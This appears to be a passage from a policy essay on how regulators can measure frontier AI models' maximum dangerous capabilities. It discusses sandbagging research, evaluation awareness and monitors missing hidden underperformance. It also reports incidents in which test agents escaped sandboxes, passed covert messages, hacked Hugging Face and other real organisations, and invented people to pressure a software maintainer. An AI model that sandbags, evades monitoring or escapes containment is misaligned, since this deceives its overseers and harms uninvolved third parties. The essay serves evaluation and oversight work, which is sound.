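Both the developer and the system could hold back. A developer can put little effort into testing, get a low score, and report it truthfully. Language models can deliberately underperform when researchers instruct or train them to, and in artificial scenarios some have done so without being told to. Examiners who can fine-tune the model can often recover the missing performance, but they are much worse at proving that a low score was deliberate.

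### How a developer can lower a score without lying

Suppose a model with a good scaffold and a large token budget breaks into a typical company network in 20% of attempts. With ten attempts per network, it would get into about 89% of networks. With only one attempt, the success rate falls to 20%. If a smaller token budget halves the chance of success, the rate falls to 10%, and if a basic scaffold halves it again, to 5%. Testing a version that also refuses two requests in five lowers the rate to 3%.

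The developer could then truthfully report that the model broke into 3 of 100 networks. Each choice also has an innocent explanation. Tokens cost money, a basic scaffold makes results easier to compare with older ones, and customers will use the version that refuses.

Of the ways a developer could hold back, the choice of which version to submit is the easiest to overlook. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can change significantly during a four-week evaluation, so the examiners may have tested something quite different from what the developer releases.

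Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had a related problem, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over some of the tasks that Fable refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index and included the older model's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one score with the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both scores is better, but neither measures what Fable could do if it didn't refuse.

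Examiners could check for a substituted version by recording a cryptographic hash of the tested model's parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and comparing it with the hash of the released model. Low effort by the developer is harder to detect. Even full records of attempts, tokens and working hours don't show what a better scaffold would have achieved, so someone other than the developer has to build one and try it.

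### Removing an ability before release

A developer may also weaken a model openly, by leaving hazardous material out of its training data or training the model to forget it ("unlearning"). If this works, the low score is accurate and the model is safer.

Unlearning often doesn't work, though. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite growing evidence that many such methods only hide an ability, which users can often bring back with the right prompt. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer who uses a shallow unlearning method could accidentally create a model that underperforms in tests.

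Examiners can check by fine-tuning the model and measuring how much work it takes to restore the ability. If a single worked example is enough, an attacker who has the parameters could restore it with almost no effort. The attacker gains little over starting with a model that never had the ability if restoring it takes months and a specialist dataset. The developer should also disclose whether it has kept the original version, because a trial of the weakened version doesn't measure what a thief could do with the original.

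### Who should run the trial?

The developer knows its model best and can use every version of it, and if it runs the trial, any hazardous findings stay inside the company. But it is the least independent examiner. It would also see the test tasks in advance and could prepare the model for them.

A paid outside evaluator is more independent and can keep its tasks secret, but it still relies on the developer for fees and access. It may also work for several developers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

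Outside evaluators are also often short of time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read on only two of them. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Three days would be far too short for a serious attempt to find a model's maximum performance.

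Government testers don't need the developer's money and can use classified knowledge of real attacks. But they have fewer specialists than the largest developers, and their government may want a domestic company to succeed. Without legal powers, they also depend on the developer for time and access. AISI also tested Astra, but could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model during long tasks.

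A fourth possibility is a rival developer, which has the skill and a motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Neither is likely to give a rival its parameters, so this probably works best for released models.

Examiners can reach different conclusions without anyone being dishonest. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio's results were mixed.

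The most practical arrangement is probably for the developer to run the full trial and an examiner chosen by the government to repeat part of it with secret tasks. The examiner could be a private company.

### Can examiners recover an ability that a model hides?

Researchers study sandbagging using models built to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets them measure what each model can do, so they know how much an examiner without the password has missed.

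Greenblatt and colleagues built such models for several tasks, including writing code and solving mathematics problems. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model less to learn from. Training on one kind of problem could also restore performance on others, even some locked with a different password.

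Poor examples recovered less of the ability, however many the researchers used. This is a serious limitation, because if only the model can do a task, there may be nobody who can write a correct example. Examiners can then reward the model's good answers instead. This often worked too, but the examiners had to recognise a good answer and have passable examples to start from.

Another method is to add small random disturbances to a model's internal workings. This tends to make a model perform worse, but if the model is sandbagging, it can also disrupt whatever is holding it back. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that the disturbances consistently raised the scores of sandbagging models. The size of the increase varied between models and tests, so examiners can't use it to work out how much a model was holding back.

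In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. AISI ran a harder test as a game between two teams. One team prepared five models. One, called Cedar, hid its ability on a wide range of tasks, and another, called Oak, hid it only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

The second team spent up to 160 hours of staff time examining the models without training them. It classified only one of the five correctly and was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It was also 95% confident that an honest model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the small model the examiners were using for comparison, padded to look larger, and they had expected a large model to do better.

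The examiners then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct example raised its scores so much that the examiners became 96% confident it was sandbagging. But they ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, and finished with two correct answers out of five, about as many as random guessing would have produced. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one example after the game, its score on those exercises rose by about 35 percentage points.

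| Check | Did it expose the hidden ability? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Not in Cedar; some suspicious signs in Oak | Frequent |
| Trying different instructions | Not in Cedar; a small gain in Oak | Frequent |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | In Cedar, but not in Oak | Some, for example when a model used double negatives |
| Random disturbances (tried after the game) | Partly, with a lot of work | Some |
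| Training on one correct example of the same task | In both | Some |

Training on an example of a different task helped with Cedar but not with Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of exercise. Training the models to stop refusing didn't raise either one's scores, so testers who use helpful-only versions may still miss an ability that a model hides without refusing.

False alarms are a big problem for anyone trying to identify a sandbagging model, but a smaller one for a regulator who wants to know a model's maximum performance. One honest model gained 10 points on science questions after the examiners trained it on a single example. The gain wasn't evidence of sandbagging, but it counts toward the model's maximum performance because an attacker who could fine-tune the model would get the same 10 points.

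The fine-tuned score could overstate what an attacker could do with the system through a website alone. Entering Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so well over half of the 35-point gain from fine-tuning probably came from what the example taught it.

### Models that know they are being tested

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*). One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

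Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. The table combines figures from OpenAI, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* and the trade outlet Forkast.

| Model | Type of test | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic's behaviour tests | About 13% |
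| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's behaviour tests | 43% for one version; 27.7% in a later comparison |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo's behaviour tests | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's behaviour tests | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding work | 9.6% |

Only some of these figures are comparable, such as those for Sol and Astra, which OpenAI gave the same coding tasks. The two results for GPT-5.5 show how much the rate can depend on the model version, the tests and the settings. Awareness has generally increased, though not with every release. Anthropic reported significantly more awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

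Counting written remarks also misses some cases of test awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic found internal signs of awareness in 6.5%. Using another method, which translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases where a model had written nothing about a test.

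Models sometimes behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic got a similar result in some tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness. It doubted that the model had been trying to deceive anyone, and suggested that recognising a test may simply have reminded the model of its principles. In Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that awareness had only modest effects on behaviour.

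These results concern how models tend to behave, not what they are capable of. A model that recognises a hacking test might still perform as well as it can, and its awareness would then not distort the measurement. Testers could check whether awareness lowers the score by suppressing the signs of it during a capability trial and seeing whether the score rises.

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised OpenAI's biology tests and held back, which would explain why Sequitur found larger improvements. That is possible, but OpenAI and Sequitur used different tests, and one may have been better at eliciting the model's full performance. Fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers from OpenAI's tests would test the suspicion better than comparing the scores.

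### Can testers catch sandbagging from the outside?

Psychologists have an old method for catching people who fake memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 12 or fewer by guessing is about 1 in 1,000, so a person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

The method has not transferred well to language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) suggests looking for that pattern but warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

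A more capable model can deliberately underperform without scoring near chance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a score that would look ordinary for a somewhat weaker model.

OpenAI also had another model read Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra. The test is evidence that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but it doesn't measure how likely Astra is to do so without instructions.

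Reading a model's reasoning also helps less if the model can solve problems without writing its reasoning out. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. AISI noted that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the estimate for Astra too high.

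### How far do constructed models resemble natural ones?

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning works comes from models that researchers built to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues warn that these models may be easier to unlock than one that has developed its own reasons for underperforming. But the latter might be easier to catch if it writes out its plan where a monitor can read it.

The AISI games involved only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of examiners. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same Llama model, which is far weaker than today's frontier models. All the tests also had clear right answers. A sandbagging model would be harder to catch on an open-ended task, such as planning an attack, where examiners often disagree about what a good answer is.

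Probes have a similar weakness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that they work better on some models than others and transfer poorly between types of deception. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that someone could train a model to resist attempts to recover its hidden abilities.

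Even so, training the system on a few correct examples takes little effort compared with the rest of a trial, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### How much access do examiners need?

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels.

At Access Level 1, examiners can send requests to the model and read its answers and written reasoning, but they can't see inside it (black-box access). They can switch off safety filters and use a helpful-only version. The developer tells them which topics it excluded from the training data and makes general statements about its own tests. This access is enough to check whether refusals explain a low score and whether a better scaffold raises it, but not to uncover an ability that the model hides well.

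Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the examiners' own data. Examiners can also see the probabilities the system assigns to possible next word-pieces, which they need to forecast rare successes. The developer describes its test methods in detail so that examiners can judge whether it made a serious effort in its own trial.

Access Level 3 lets examiners read and change the model's internal activity (white-box access) and gives them more control over fine-tuning. The developer also provides its full internal reports and transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Examiners can then look for signs that the model is aware of being tested, even when this doesn't appear in its output, and check the developer's published results against its records.

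Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three terms in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They consider Level 1 the minimum for outside evaluations. But the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so there is a good argument that a trial of maximum performance needs Level 2.

The first two levels allow at least 20 working days and the third allows more. Actual access has often been much shorter. For example, Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

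The AISI game is the best evidence that examiners find more with more access, because the same examiners caught Cedar only when they had training access. The Mythos Preview results suggest that white-box access also helps, but Anthropic's own staff did that work. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a model whose parameters were not public.

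Apollo argues that outside evaluators should get white-box access by default whenever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. It also wants them to have whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit commercially from such a rule, but the rule is still sensible because it would stop a developer from using a good method itself and denying it to outsiders.

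The main objection is security. The probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access could help someone reconstruct some of the parameters. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and the data used to fine-tune that version could help criminals if it leaked.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Examiners could work through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, or visit the developer's offices. Temporary accounts and background checks would also help, although these measures take staff time to set up. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

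The security objection is therefore weak against fine-tuning through a controlled interface, which is also the method with the best record of recovering hidden abilities. It is stronger against white-box access, which carries greater risks and has less certain benefits for capability trials.

As a safeguard, Charnock and colleagues suggest recording which files examiners open and what they do, but a developer that kept those records could learn the secret test tasks. The Commission can make developers switch off such logging in its own evaluations. A third party could also keep the records instead of the developer and open them only if it suspected a leak.

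## What do the trials cost, and what can go wrong in them?

A serious trial of one dangerous ability probably costs a frontier developer between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training the model. Delaying the release can cost much more. Trials can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, models taking hacking tests broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

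### The price of an attempt

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 per run on average in its hacking tests, and always less than $60. A few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run.

Newer models can be more expensive. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. It charged 90% less for text the model had already processed and 25% more for storing new text. Suppose an attempt uses all 50 million tokens, of which 95% are repeated text, 4% are new input and 1% are output. The cost is then:

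47.5 × $1 + 2 × $12.50 + 0.5 × $50 = $97.50

The expense comes from repeating the trials many times. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, mostly with cheaper models and shorter tasks. It skipped one model on one set of web-browsing tasks because that alone would have cost about $20,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times to get reliable results would raise the total to about $320,000.

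The strongest models tend to cost the most to test. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark about natural hazards and the Earth's systems, testing cost $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 and under $45 for each of the two cheapest models.

*EarlyEval* (2026) describes how to save money by predicting a run's outcome partway through and stopping the run early. This is useful for comparing products, but in a maximum-performance trial it could cut off the late successes that testers most need to see.

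### A worked budget

Suppose testers want to know how often Astra can break into company networks. They build 100 practice networks and have Astra attack each one ten times. Computing costs $100 per attempt, or $100,000 in total. Six specialists work on the trial for 20 working days, which the EU Code gives as an example of enough time. METR assumes skilled work costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the specialists' time costs $144,000. A human expert also spends 20 hours attacking each network for comparison, which adds $300,000 at the same rate.

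| Attempts per network | Token limit per attempt | Computing | Staff and human comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 million | $100,000 | $444,000 | $544,000 |
| 100 | 50 million | $1 million | $444,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10 | 500 million | $1 million | $444,000 | $1.4 million |
| 100 | 500 million | $10 million | $444,000 | $10.4 million |

The table shows the cost if every attempt uses its full allowance. Successful attempts end early, so raising the limit tenfold would cost somewhat less than ten times as much. However, the table leaves out the cost of building the networks and the practice runs, which could easily double the computing bill.

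In the cheapest version, people cost more than computing, as is common when testers need a human comparison group. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, involved 71 attempts by human experts. If each attempt took the full eight hours allowed, the experts' time was worth about $85,000 at $150 an hour. Most of the tasks METR originally used to measure time horizons also took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so METR needs longer tasks as models improve. At the same rate, 71 attempts lasting 40 hours each would cost $426,000.

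An uplift trial can cost as much. With two groups of 400 people, and each person working 20 hours at $30 an hour, pay alone would come to $480,000.

Secure facilities are harder to price because many trials share them. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). At $150 an hour each, their time would cost about $3.6 million a month. Anthropic did this mainly to protect its models and internal systems, but testing such models safely would require some of the same protection.

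Even so, these are small sums for a frontier developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, which is probably too low for the newest ones. The cheapest trial in the table would cost about 1% of that or less, and the most expensive would cost 10% to 21%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, enough to use up the $100,000 computing budget in under five days.

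Spending more money can't always shorten a trial. Testers can run a thousand attempts side by side, but that doesn't make any single attempt faster. In the Anthropic tests that went wrong in 2026, the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run. If a run with ten times as many tokens took ten times as long, the longest of these would last about two weeks. Testers with only 20 working days could then do little more than one round, with no time to find out why the model failed and try again.

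Some outside assessments already last much longer than 20 working days. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, it was measuring how fast the company's models were improving, not the maximum performance of one model.

### What delay costs

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $5 million a day more than the old one. Waiting 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, would then cost the developer $140 million, about 250 times as much as the cheapest trial in the table. Society would lose less, say $30 million, since customers could use the old model or a rival's in the meantime.

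In the earlier example about a developer's incentives, extra testing prevented $10 million of damage on average, which isn't enough to justify the delay. It would be enough if the chance of misuse were above 3% instead of 1%, or the damage above $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Both are plausible for a model that could help with a biological weapon or attack many companies at once, but much less plausible for a model only slightly better than those already on sale.

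Developers can avoid much of the delay by starting the trial before the model is finished, or by releasing the model to a small group while testing continues. If they start early, the final version may be more capable than the one tested.

Delaying release also does not prevent harm from a model used inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

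### Who should pay?

Developers should pay for trials of their own models, because they profit from the release and can afford it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories to the EU Code must already give outside evaluators adequate time, information and other resources, such as computing budgets and engineering help.

A regulator could keep evaluators from depending on the developers they test by charging every large developer a fee and hiring the evaluators itself. The FDA pays for much of its review of new medicines this way. Critics worry that this makes the agency too eager to please the industry, but at least drug companies can't choose a more lenient reviewer.

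A bill of half a million dollars would ruin many start-ups. Defenders of the EU's rules reply, mostly correctly, that the duty to test starts at 10^25 training operations, which few companies reach. That many operations would take an H100, a widely used AI chip, about 7 million hours at 40% of its top speed and cost roughly $17 million at $2.50 an hour. For a developer that barely crossed the threshold, the cheapest trial in the table would add about 3% to the computing bill, but the most expensive would add 60%.

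The threshold will also cover more companies as chips get cheaper. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, the speaker notes that the Code's chairs have publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10^26. The speaker adds that the exemption for "similarly safe" models lets a company that releases large, medium and small models together put most of its effort into the large one. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage expected big companies to have little trouble with the draft's rules for frontier models, with one exception.

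High costs are probably a bigger problem for independent testers than for small developers. One full run of PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce machine-learning research, costs about $9,500, so running six models three times each costs over $150,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that such prices make independent and academic testing unaffordable and have led to the rise of private firms that can afford it. If governments want academics to check developers' results, they will have to pay for some of the computing.

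### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

The problem began during training, when OpenAI ran copies of its models as agents inside *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can affect. Many of the agents weren't allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other. But they could get software from a service inside OpenAI, and in May some of them found ways to leave messages there and to reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May. When the service broke down in early July, the people who rebuilt it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They resumed hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had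 found new ways out.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions on other organisations' computers, and by 11 July they had got into Hugging Face's computers.

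Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Containment failed because the sandbox depended on a shared service with flaws that nobody knew about. Monitoring failed too, because OpenAI wasn't running the software it already had for checking models' reasoning for signs of trouble on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

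Testers deliberately create some of the conditions that made this trial dangerous, because they want to find a model's maximum performance. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the break-in, and that returning the model to its normal ChatGPT setup could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The break-in also made the measurement less reliable, because agents that shared notes weren't making independent attempts, and most of the agents had already got the answer by cheating.

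OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated and encrypted the research model. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. OpenAI also tightened its sandboxes and is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It reported significant costs and delays to its research.

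### Anthropic's search through its test runs

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic started checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins.

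Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet was available. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

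A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) reports that the company's first count was too low because its search had missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside hacking tests, and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

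TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, since one partner built all four tests. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved so differently once there. The supply chain is still the better place for a regulator to start, because a regulator can require a sealed sandbox today, while nobody can reliably train a model never to be reckless.

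Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added software that blocks an attempt to escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers of pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules:

- run tests without internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation
- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision
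- confirm that each task has a solution
- tell the model which systems it may attack, as an instruction and not as a description of its surroundings
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds

These rules are sensible, but the one about solutions is hard to follow in a maximum-performance trial. Testers need tasks that are too hard for today's models, and they may be unable to confirm that a task is solvable if no person or model has ever solved it. They can avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves, but this makes the tasks somewhat less realistic.

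Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. However, the live blocking software reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

### When a government runs the trial

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two companies' disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern. AISI reported a case of its own on 4 August, and Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

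AISI's case is the most relevant to regulators because a government body designed the trial. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

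AISI had given the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. It hadn't told them what they must not do online, and it wasn't monitoring the runs live. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security staff noticing the problem.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. That seems unlikely, since AISI has no model to sell and was reporting its own mistakes.

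AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls for its simulated networks. A test with no internet access could understate what an attacker could do, because the model couldn't download tools or look things up. Testers can avoid much of this problem by allowing access only to approved sites or keeping copies of the tools inside the sandbox.

### Dangerous results and dangerous versions

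A successful trial produces information that criminals would want. A transcript may contain a working attack, and readers can learn from a detailed report on elicitation which scaffold and training data bring out the ability. Even a score alone can help criminals if it shows that 100 attempts are usually enough. Testers can publish the score, the budget and the general type of method, and give the rest only to the regulator.

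Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public report because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. A regulator should see the complete report and make developers state whether each deletion protects the public or the company.

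Trials may also require versions of a model that are more dangerous than anything on sale, such as one fine-tuned to be good at biology and never to refuse. Anyone who stole that version would not have to repeat the testers' work. The models in Anthropic's July incidents still had their safety training, so a trial with helpful-only versions, which lack that training, needs containment at least as strong as those models needed.

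Safeguards can also be missing because of ordinary lapses. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one in which contractors used the company's models without those filters. Developers should keep a register of every version with reduced safeguards, restrict who can use each one, and encrypt it after the trial. Deleting it would be safer, but then nobody could check the result or repeat the test with a better scaffold.

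### Does the regulator share responsibility?

No regulator ordered the July tests that went wrong. If one had, it would share responsibility for the conditions it set. A regulator that requires a version without safeguards, very hard tasks and a huge token budget creates much of the danger. The developer or evaluator running the sandbox would still be responsible for keeping it sealed. AISI took a similar view of its own case when it accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the agents' behaviour.

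The FAA's evacuation tests have also hurt people, but those people had volunteered. The maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive in AISI's test had not agreed to take part, and neither had Hugging Face. A regulator should therefore approve the containment plan as well as the test methods, and be able to stop the trial.

People harmed by a trial might struggle to get compensation from the regulator. The EU must compensate people for damage that its institutions cause, but its courts normally require a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so a careful trial that went wrong might not qualify. In the US, the government is largely immune from claims over officials' policy choices, which could include a decision to order a demanding trial. A compensation fund paid for by developers' fees would avoid a long argument over fault.

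Sharing the blame could make regulators timid, so that they order only easy trials. But developers already run dangerous trials for their own purposes, and an order with strict containment rules could make those trials safer.

The EU's limits on logging may leave nobody watching the model during a trial. The Commission can have a developer's logging switched off, and under the Code, signatories are not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing their inputs and outputs. The Commission's own testers, or a third party, should therefore monitor every run live and have the authority to end it.

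## How long does a demonstrated maximum stay true?

A result that specifies its methods, budget and date stays true, but within weeks it can become a poor guide to what people can do with the model. In the invented certificate, a model broke into none of 300 company networks in November 2026. That will still be true in 2030, but by then an attacker may have better scaffolds and cheaper computing than the testers had.

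An old result can become misleading because people find better ways to use the same model, the developer updates it, or newer models overtake it.

### How a result goes out of date

Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31.1% to 54% within weeks of the model's launch. This contradicts a claim that the model could never score above 31.1%, but not a claim that it scored 31.1% at the original cost, because each puzzle cost far more with the scaffold.

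Cheaper computing can raise attainable performance even if nobody invents a new method. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, each attempt costs €100 and an attacker has €1,000. Ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to €25, the attacker can afford forty attempts and the chance rises to 33%.

Updates are easier to handle, because the developer makes them and can test the new version before releasing it. But the new version may keep the old name, as happened with Mythos Preview.

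A newer model doesn't by itself change what an older one can do. It mainly makes the older model's result matter less, because an attacker who can use the newer model has little reason to choose the older one. However, people can use the newer model to write scaffolds or training examples for the older one, so a model may become somewhat more dangerous after others have overtaken it.

Sometimes a score changes because the testers made a mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it tests new models, records that in March 2026 the group corrected a statistical error affecting its measurements. Testers should keep their raw data so that they can recalculate a score without repeating the trial.

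### What a doubling time of 3.6 months implies

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour.

If the trend continues for t months, the time horizon grows by a factor of

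2^(t / 3.6)

That is about 1.8 times in three months, 3.2 times in six months and ten times in a year.

METR's trend measures improvement across successive models, so it doesn't imply that a model with a 10-hour time horizon today will have an 18-hour one in three months. That model will improve only as much as new scaffolds, tools and cheaper computing allow, and the trend doesn't measure those gains separately.

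Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance in AI probably came from the software around models, such as code interpreters and checking tools. If so, older models might also perform better with those tools. But METR found no significant difference between its simple scaffolds and the developers' elaborate ones, which suggests that the models themselves account for a large share of the growth in performance on METR's tasks.

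A certificate for one model therefore doesn't expire after 3.6 months, but it provides very little information about the developer's next model. A developer that releases a new model every three months should expect each one to have nearly twice the time horizon of the last. The developer would then find it hard to argue that the new model is "similarly safe" because it is about as capable as the old one.

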